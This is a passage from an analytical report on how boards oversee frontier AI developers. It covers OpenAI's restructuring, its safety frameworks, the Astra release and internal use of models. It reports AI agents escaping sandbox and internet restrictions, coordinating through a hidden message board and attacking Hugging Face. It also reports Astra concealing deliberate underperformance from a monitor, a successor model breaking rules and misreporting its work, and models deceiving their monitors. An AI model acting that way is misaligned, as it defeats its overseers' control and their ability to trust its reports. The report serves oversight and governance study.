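| Selling the company or its material assets | Yes, if control changes |
| Issuing more Class N stock, the special stock that gives the Foundation its control | Only if control changes |
| Creating or issuing other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions | Yes, if control changes or an amendment to the certificate materially reduces the Class N rights |
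| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's Class N rights | Yes for a material change to the certificate, but not for the bylaws alone |

The attorney general must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to moving either headquarters out of California.

The mission-only rule is in Article III, so OpenAI Group cannot delete it without the Foundation's approval. The 21-day notice requirement might not apply, because it covers a change to the "mission," and the company could delete the rule without changing the mission. Deleting it would still break a separate commitment to have the rule in the certificate. The memorandum requires "advance notice" of a material change to the SSC's authority but sets no minimum number of days.

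The 21 days start only when the attorney general has all the material facts. If the Foundation sends a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027, the attorney general's office treats it as filed on Monday, March 8, and the Foundation can consent on March 29 at the earliest. Meanwhile, the attorney general may hire experts, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

Three weeks is long enough for the attorney general to prepare a lawsuit, although the memorandum does not expressly grant a veto. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* adds that both attorneys general agreed not to object provided that OpenAI meets the conditions. The California text gives nobody else a right to enforce it, so a user or employee who sees a breach can only report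 it and rely on the state to act.

One large gap is that the Foundation's control of appointments and its six approval rights last only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give that stock up. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control and require notice. The directors would also have to explain how it served the mission.

### When a law requires a company to follow its own policy

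An attorney general negotiated with OpenAI because the company needed permission to restructure. Most developers never need such permission, and their safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. A legislature can give these policies legal force by requiring companies to publish them and penalizing companies that don't follow them.

California did this in the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. They must:

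- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it

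A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a one-month delay would lose the developer $0.5 billion in revenue, as much as the maximum penalty for 500 violations. Directors might worry more about a finding that the company broke its own published safety rules than about the fine.

The law lists topics that a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the state will hold it to, which gives its lawyers a reason to write that it "may" do something rather than that it "will."

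The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for a similar document. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories write a safety and security framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. The Code also requires technical documentation for officials to review, according to CIO Dive, so European officials may see more than the public does.

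More such laws are likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework that would codify state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than presenting its Preparedness Framework as the one that satisfies these rules. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code.

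| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with the laws |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, the same weapons plus radiological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
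| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and any model that reaches Critical | Covers some, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Highest capability level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | No automatic halt, but no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it judges that a model needs it and it is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |

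Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "a watered-down version" of the older one. It objects that California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer document, which casts doubt on the promises that appear only in the older one.

The critics are right that the most important promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which tells management to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, the top tier of the Frontier Governance Framework describes such a model in almost the same words but doesn't tell management to stop. The two documents differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest, because OpenAI decides under both whether a model needs it. The newer Frontier Governance Framework often covers more. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, and it includes manipulation, although OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as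 exploratory.

If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would break the older Preparedness Framework, but California would need to find a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework. A state lawyer could point out that the Frontier Governance Framework describes the two documents as "together" setting out OpenAI's practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for detail on deployment decisions. A court might not accept that this makes every promise in the Preparedness Framework enforceable. The lawyer's better argument might be that OpenAI misled the public if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and did not.

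Before critics attacked the arrangement, OpenAI (2026) explained it in releasing the newer framework. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. A fair argument for the separation is that if every promise exposed a company to a penalty, the company would have a reason to delete its most ambitious ones.

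The directors can keep both documents and still remove most of the doubt by passing a resolution that forbids the chief executive from continuing to develop a Critical model without approved safeguards. The halt then binds management regardless of what California can enforce.

### Who can rewrite a framework

The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a designate decides whether to adopt them, as with decisions about a model. Whoever decides also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for the group. The SSC may review decisions and the board may reverse them, but the framework does not require either to approve a change beforehand. The chief executive can therefore loosen a limit on their own authority, leaving the directors to notice the change and reverse it.

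The legal department runs the process for the Frontier Governance Framework. Management presents material updates to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the EU's Code. Both bodies receive the updates "for oversight," wording that does not require a vote. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update.

Anthropic gave its directors a larger role. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to publish any new version before it took effect. The February 2026 rewrite was subject to that procedure, so the board had to approve dropping the commitment to stop. The trust could not veto the change, though it can choose different directors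 later.

Anthropic's procedure is the better model for a limit on management. It makes the directors responsible for changes to the limit, but it does not prevent them, as the rewrite showed.

### Why a rule might need to stay easy to change

A board may have good reasons to keep a rule out of the certificate. Anthropic adjusted its capability thresholds three times between April and July 2026. To make such corrections in its certificate, a listed company would have to send stockholders a formal proposal and hold a vote, which usually takes weeks or months. In the meantime, management would have to apply a test the directors knew was wrong.

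But an easily changed document can still go out of date. OpenAI's management could amend the Preparedness Framework in a day, and the framework calls for a review at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that the April 2025 text still describes a company with one board. In that text, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company designated Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026, and released it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It instead described its safeguards for Astra in a series of announcements, which it can replace without following an amendment procedure.

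A board can deal with both problems by dividing a rule among several documents. The developer with the biology limit might do it like this:

| Part of the rule | Document | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on releasing a model that makes mass killing materially easier | Published board resolution | The full board |
| The safety committee's authority to set the test standards | Published committee charter | The full board |
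| The pass marks and the 500 hours of testing | Published policy | The safety committee |
| The exam questions | Confidential procedure | The outside laboratory |

The board could also make the numbers easier to tighten than to loosen. The chief executive could tighten them at once, but loosening them would require a committee vote and 30 days' public notice. The looser number would not apply to a model already in testing.

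Suppose the committee votes on May 3 to raise the permitted number of usable answers from 3 to 6, and publishes the change that day, effective June 2. The laboratory starts testing a new model on May 20 and finds 5 usable answers. The model fails, even if the laboratory finishes in July, because testing began while the limit was still 3. The committee can correct a standard it thinks is too strict, but the new standard doesn't apply to a model whose testing starts before the change takes effect.

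To prevent neglect, the resolution could forbid new releases unless the committee has reviewed the policy in the past 12 months. Management would then have a commercial reason to put the review on the agenda.

### Rules the public cannot read

Some of the most important documents at OpenAI are still unpublished:

- the Foundation board's unanimous written consent of September 15, 2024, which defines the SSC's authority
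- the contract that gives the SSC its approval right over OpenAI Group's safety decisions
- the Support and Services Agreement, under which OpenAI Group provides the Foundation with staff and technology
- the details of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy
- the full framework that OpenAI's public EU summary describes
- the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which governs how staff classify and escalate incidents

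A developer has good reason to keep parts of an incident plan secret, because an attacker could use them, but much less reason to keep secret what a safety committee has authority to approve. The California memorandum requires the committee's approval right to still match its practice before the restructuring, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing the written consent.

The contract needs particular attention because the two boards that can amend it share nearly all their directors. They must send the attorney general any material amendment "promptly," but that may be after they have made it. The directors still owe duties to the Foundation, and publishing the contract would let outsiders see whether they had weakened it.

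Secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude about compliance. Of the 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain judged in September that OpenAI was meeting five and partly meeting one. It called three potentially breached, one uncertain and two not yet due. It could only presume that OpenAI was meeting the remaining eight, which include the SSC's contractual approval right.

At Anthropic, the main document to look for is the agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described the trust's purpose and powers but did not publish the agreement. American securities rules require a company going public to attach exhibits to its registration statement, including its certificate of incorporation, its bylaws and the documents that define its security holders' rights. A director or investor should therefore start with the exhibits to Anthropic's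 October 2026 filing. A summary in the prospectus is a poor substitute, because the agreement's exact wording determines who can change the trustees' powers.

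## Applying the rules to a model release

A board's limits come under the most pressure when management wants to launch a model. The company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and someone has to decide whether the test results are good enough. At OpenAI the chief executive normally makes that decision, while at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it together. The directors mostly hear about the decision and may step in.

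### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a launch if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to offer outside the company, and any big change to an older one, such as publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, but the scores don't bind the group. The group can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

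If the model has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower launch. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible," a standard that slightly favors launching.

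| Question | Who decides | Who is only informed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this launch? | The Safety Advisory Group, in doubtful cases | Nobody named |
| Has the model reached a threshold? | The Safety Advisory Group, subject to the chief executive's final say | Employees, who may ask for a summary |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The chief executive or a designate, after the group's recommendation | Employees, who may ask for a summary |
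| Does the model launch? | The chief executive or a designate | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has "visibility" |
| Does the decision stand? | The board, which may reverse it, and the SSC, which may require safeguards or a halt | The public, through published results |

The framework does not require directors to vote before a launch. If the board does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. That suits a company that releases models often, but directors who hear about a launch late have lost much of their power over it. OpenAI can still withdraw the model from its own servers, but that does not undo what people have already done with it.

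### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic used to work in much the same way, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a capability report and, where necessary, a safeguards report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on both. If they decided to go ahead, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before deployment, but did not need either body's approval.

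Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied on risk reports instead. The same two executives normally approve them. The board and the trust are only informed, except when a report relies heavily on the risk from other developers.

The reports follow their own schedule, which may not match Anthropic's launches. A director should ask which report covers the model about to launch, and how much more capable that model is than those the report assessed.

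Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision on a safety case to a "corporate governance body." That phrase could describe Alphabet's directors or a council of managers. If it means the council, the directors may not even be informed, so they should find out which body it refers to.

### The committee's power below the thresholds

Management must act when a model crosses a risk threshold. The SSC can also require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

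The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, so a chatbot that gave terrible advice to suicidal users could pass every test in it. The SSC could still require OpenAI to fix the chatbot before launch. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (The Independent, *Who is Zico Kolter?*). His examples included stolen model weights and agents that leak data after reading a malicious text.

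The committee can also let a launch go ahead with conditions, such as limiting it to vetted customers or requiring extra monitoring. Directors who hesitate to cancel a launch may be much more willing to do this.

The framework gives the committee less power than the restructuring agreements do, leaving any reversal to the full board. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not updated the framework to include the power in the agreements. Without that update, which would take one sentence, a manager who had read only the framework could reasonably think the committee's objection needs a board vote to take effect.

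### What Kolter told the court

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used its power, because its proceedings were confidential. The first public answer came in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." Many other times, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

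Not For Private Gain, which publishes these extracts from the transcript, treats them as evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise about the committee's power. They are the best evidence available, but they leave out nearly everything a judge of the committee would want to know:

- which models the committee delayed, and for how long
- what worried its members, and what management changed
- whether the committee gave an order, or asked and management agreed
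- whether either request came after the October 2025 restructuring

The last gap weakens the evidence most because the committee had existed for more than a year before the restructuring. Both requests could therefore have come before the promise they are supposed to confirm.

It is also hard to tell why management has not pushed back. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. A dispute over an expensive delay would be more informative, but there is no public record of one.

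Delays caused by requests for data may matter more in practice than the two formal ones. A director can delay a launch by asking for another test result, without accusing anyone of recklessness. But such a delay may leave no record of a decision, which makes it hard for the attorneys general to count. The committee could solve this by recording each request, the date of the answer and the effect on the launch.

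Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety." Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer. That may read too much into an answer about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop a launch.

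### The Astra release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The company paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for government agencies to test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

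Although the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until management specifies safeguards, OpenAI paused only part of the work. It had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the halt did not apply. It could also argue that the new controls were the specified safeguards, and that it had therefore met the condition for continuing on the day it announced the problem. The second defense should worry a board, because it would let the same managers discover the danger, write the standard and lift the halt within a day.

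As of August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a burden for a company short of chips. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that outsiders could not yet judge the new protections because OpenAI had not published a full account of the Hugging Face incident, which involved other models. OpenAI published its technical report eight days later.

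On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

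The designation was cautious. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of Astra's successful attacks was against a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use that result to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, though it could have.

### Were the safeguards sufficient?

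In "Path to Astra," the September 1 announcement, OpenAI described protections against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorized.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Training Astra to refuse harmful requests | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping hackers, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training Astra to stay within its instructions | Astra never attacked decoy systems placed near a very hard task; GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests |
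| Monitoring | Automated systems read the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task |
| Restricted access | A small group of testers gets the most advanced cyber abilities first, and defenders get them later |

About one in twelve of the trick requests still got past Astra's own refusals. OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch those, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks would succeed in practice. The company expected the filters to interrupt some innocent work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could include work unrelated to cybersecurity.

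OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the launch, attributes the decision to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what the SSC did, so the committee may have examined the launch closely or only received the papers.

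A director reading the system card would have had reason to ask for more time. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when the model acted as an agent. Under the Preparedness Framework, an unfinished outside test does not count against a launch, so OpenAI was free to go ahead.

OpenAI also found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When testers told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably if Astra tried it.

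Testers had instructed Astra to cheat, and there is no evidence that it cheated on its own. But a low score shows that a model is below a threshold only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement both rest partly on low scores. The framework suggests two remedies: a testing method that overcomes underperformance, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Directors should ask which one management used.

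Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caveat to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. This caveat would have been useful to the SSC before September 3.

### The missing standard

Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need," because the framework still listed none for Critical models.

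OpenAI says the framework worked because it gave the company a way to notice the danger and a plan for slowing down, as it had in 2025 when OpenAI's models approached the High threshold in biology. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. It also accepted part of the criticism in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

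The critics are right about the order of events, and OpenAI is right that its warning system worked, but neither point establishes whether the safeguards were good enough. No earlier standard defined "sufficiently minimize", so its meaning was left to the judgment of the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership at the end of August. They may have judged well, but outsiders have no standard against which to check their decision.

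The directors had 25 days between the first warning and the designation. The SSC could have used that time to approve a short written standard, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on the complete system, before anyone knew how Astra would score. This would have been late, but better than having no standard.

### A delay outside the framework

On September 28, OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users accurately what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off in training a model to be persistent, which makes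 it less likely to give up at an obstacle but more likely to break a rule to get past it.

These were faults in behavior, and OpenAI did not present them as crossing a capability threshold. The case suggests that management will sometimes delay a model when no published threshold requires it. Outsiders can learn little from a delay alone, since in this case nothing public indicates whether the SSC played any part.

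Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the delay a good decision in an NPR interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026). She was less sure that any developer with "a competitor breathing down their neck" would weigh the risks as the public would like.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most release rules apply only when a company offers a model to outsiders. A developer that never launches a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

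OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment unevenly. It applies to any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only staff will use it. After that, the requirements depend on the type of danger:

| Level the model reaches | What OpenAI requires for internal use |
|---|---|
| High in biology | Security controls; protections against misuse are due only before an outside launch |
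| High in cybersecurity | Security controls, plus protections against unauthorized actions by the model before large-scale internal use |
| High in self-improvement | Security controls |
| Critical in any category | Sufficient safeguards during development, and a halt until management has specified them |

The self-improvement row is surprising because its only specific requirement is for security controls, which mainly keep other people from stealing or tampering with the model. The most important use of a model at that level is internal, since it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant.

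The other rules on internal use are narrower. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only models that might evade oversight, while Google DeepMind's internal safety cases and Anthropic's 14-day wait concern AI that does AI research.

For Astra, OpenAI went further than its framework's general language. It required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted it for an initial period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and gave staff a way to stop its work. Inc. Russia reports that by November OpenAI had also built Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and can stop them. These measures are sensible, but management introduced them and could withdraw them.

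The question of internal use became more pressing on November 24, when Axios reported on both companies' unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources and described employees who doubt that anyone can release the strongest models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. The sources also described models that gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

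Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds a middle course in which companies would offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical products. OpenAI, replying to Axios, pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

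Although the sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, Anthropic's reply is correct, and a board should act on it. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse by customers. It offers much less protection against a model that deceives its own developers, and it may increase that danger if the company uses the model heavily and publishes nothing about it.

It isn't clear that OpenAI's directors have the same power over internal use as over releases. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the SSC as overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment," which surely includes internal work, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a release. A manager could argue that the committee can require safeguards on an internal model but can't shut it off. The committee could answer that a ban on internal use is itself a safeguard. The unpublished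 contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group may settle the point.

Another board could avoid the argument by tying its limit to the first use of a model instead of its release:

> The chief executive may not let anyone, including an automated agent, use a new model, except to test it, until it has passed the alignment tests that the safety committee has approved. An unfinished test counts as a failure. The chief executive must tell the committee's chair within 24 hours of the start of internal use.

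Under this rule, a model that the company never sells still has to pass the tests before it can write the company's code.

### A close result and a rival's launch

The hypothetical developer with the biology limit has a threshold of 35 points on the laboratory's weapons-planning exam. The laboratory planned to give the exam to 60 science graduates using the new model. So far 24 have finished, with an average score of 34, and the other 36 need 12 more days. A rival will launch a similar model in seven days, and the sales staff want to launch first.

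The result is closer than it looks. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 24 people has a standard error of 10 ÷ √24, or about 2 points. On these results alone, there is roughly a 30% chance that the true average is 35 or higher.

The table applies each written rule to these facts, assuming that the exam measures each developer's own biology threshold.

| Rule | Effect on the launch | What the directors must do |
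|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Staff must finish the automated tests, but the exam would be a deep dive and therefore optional; the chief executive may launch without it | Nothing, unless they choose to reverse the decision |
| The SSC's power, with the mission-only rule | The committee may require the remaining 12 days of testing, although the score is below the threshold | Nothing; if they take up the question, they must ignore lost sales |
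| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the evidence is strong enough | Nothing, unless the argument for launching leans heavily on the rival; then the board and the LTBT must both approve |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No safety case is due unless the company finds that the model has reached the critical level | Nothing |
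| The hypothetical biology limit | The unfinished exam counts as reaching the threshold, so the company can't launch until the safeguards pass | Enforce the limit, or publish a written exception of up to 30 days |

Only the biology limit stops the launch automatically. The developers' frameworks leave the decision with managers or an unnamed body, and the SSC's power works only if its members know about the problem and choose to act.

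The rival's announced launch date does not meet OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its own safeguards. A member of the SSC may not argue that OpenAI will lose customers, but may argue that a 12-day delay protects few people if an equally dangerous model will be on sale in a week, because that argument is about harm to humanity. The argument is weak here because nobody at OpenAI has tested the rival's model.

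At Anthropic, relying on that argument could move the decision to the board and the trust, so managers in a hurry have a reason to leave the competitor out of their report. Directors should ask what the launch date would be if there were no competitors.

Under the biology limit, management can still give the model to outside testers immediately. It can also skip the rest of the exam and have the laboratory test the safeguards for 500 hours. If the 500 hours are the testers' combined total, ten people working 50 hours each could finish within the week. The company could then launch on the same day as its rival if the safeguards passed. The board should have specified in the rule how to count the hours.

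Otherwise, the company waits for the other 36 graduates. They would need to average about 35.7 to bring the overall average up to 35. If they average less, the model is below the threshold and can launch five days after the rival's.

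## Getting the facts to the board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a model's release only if its members learn of a reason to. They are part-time directors, and most of what they know about a model comes from the managers whose decisions they have to check. Serious warnings can fail to reach the board even if nobody lies. If warnings pass through four people on their way from an engineer to the board, and each person passes on 80% of the serious ones they receive, about 41% (0.8⁴) of the serious warnings reach the board.

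### What a monitoring report contains

A monitoring report in Carver's model contains the chief executive's interpretation of a policy, the argument that it is reasonable, and the data on compliance. *A Carver Policy Governance Guide* asks directors to judge all three. Directors who receive only the data have to decide on the spot whether they like it. The chief executive must therefore guess their standard in advance, which changes with who attends the meeting.

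Suppose a hypothetical developer has this limit: "The chief executive may not let a model under test connect to any outside computer system that the safety committee has not approved." A quarterly report on it might read like this:

| Part | What the chief executive writes |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | Any attempt that gets through to an unapproved address is a breach, even if no data moves. Compliance means no breaches, with monitors covering at least 95% of test runs. |
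| Why it is reasonable | One connection is enough for a model to fetch tools or leak data. An outside security firm reviewed the 95% figure. |
| Data | Staff carried out 4,000 runs. Monitors covered 3,200 of them and found two breaches, which staff stopped within 30 minutes. |

The chief executive admits breaking the limit twice. The coverage figure is more worrying, because monitors watched only 80% of the runs. The monitored runs had one breach in 1,600, and at that rate the other 800 runs would contain about half a breach. But staff may have left those runs unmonitored because they were unusual, and unusual runs may be the dangerous ones. A director who read only "two breaches, both stopped" wouldn't know to ask about the unmonitored runs.

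Directors of an AI developer need enough technical knowledge, or enough help, to tell whether the data prove what the chief executive claims. The Carver guide says directors needn't be accountants to govern finances, since calculating liquidity takes accounting but deciding how much risk is too much takes only careful thought. This is less reassuring at an AI developer because nobody has a settled method for showing that a model stayed inside its test environment, whereas accountants do have one for calculating liquidity.

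Directors also need reports they can read. Oakland Community College forbids its chief executive from giving the board needlessly long or complex information, or from mixing monitoring data with background reading and papers for decisions.

### Managers, risk officers and auditors

Management briefings are the fastest channel, since a chief executive can call a director within minutes. The people who run a test also know most about it. But managers choose what to include, and they usually want the project to continue. When the OpenAI board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. Even a candid chief executive can pass on only what the staff have reported.

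A chief risk officer is a senior manager who tracks risks across a company without running the businesses that create them. American rules require the largest banks to have one who reports both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Reporting to the committee lets the officer take bad news to directors without asking permission. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of this job, but also approves risk reports together with the chief executive. A board shouldn't rely on that officer alone to criticize a decision the officer helped make.

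Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. The team could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose the auditors pick 50 security alerts at random each month and trace who learned of each one. If 12 never got past the on-call staff, the board learns of a problem that managers could not have included in a briefing because they didn't know about it.

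Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practices. The last problem is serious in such a new field. Few people can judge whether a monitor for AI agents works well, and many of them already work for the developers.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical access auditors need, how often they should report, and whether to employ them or hire an outside firm. Employees can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent, though it may want its contract renewed. An annual audit is too slow for a company that trains several models a year, so a board would do better with small, frequent checks.

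### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of warnings that staff saw and leaders did not act on. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents that were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

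OpenAI gives most of these dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note for others on an internal software server, which grew into a message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| May 26 | Agents had reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
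| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, a day after agents took control of the server | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed the server | Responders found the takeover and shut the server down, but their leaders did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered |
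| July 7 | OpenAI resumed hacking tests after repairs | The staff running the tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | Security staff found evidence on July 20 that OpenAI's agents were involved |
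| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI made the connection to the attack 55 days after its staff's first sighting. The July 5 row is the most useful for directors. By then, both the internal team and the on-call staff had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the crash did not know what their colleagues had found. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests. Four days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

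The June decision is easier to defend than it looks, because the staff on call were watching a hacking test, in which some suspicious activity was normal, and they didn't know what would follow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) nevertheless put the decision near the top of its account. OpenAI does not defend it strongly, and admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident and that it should have responded sooner to some of them.

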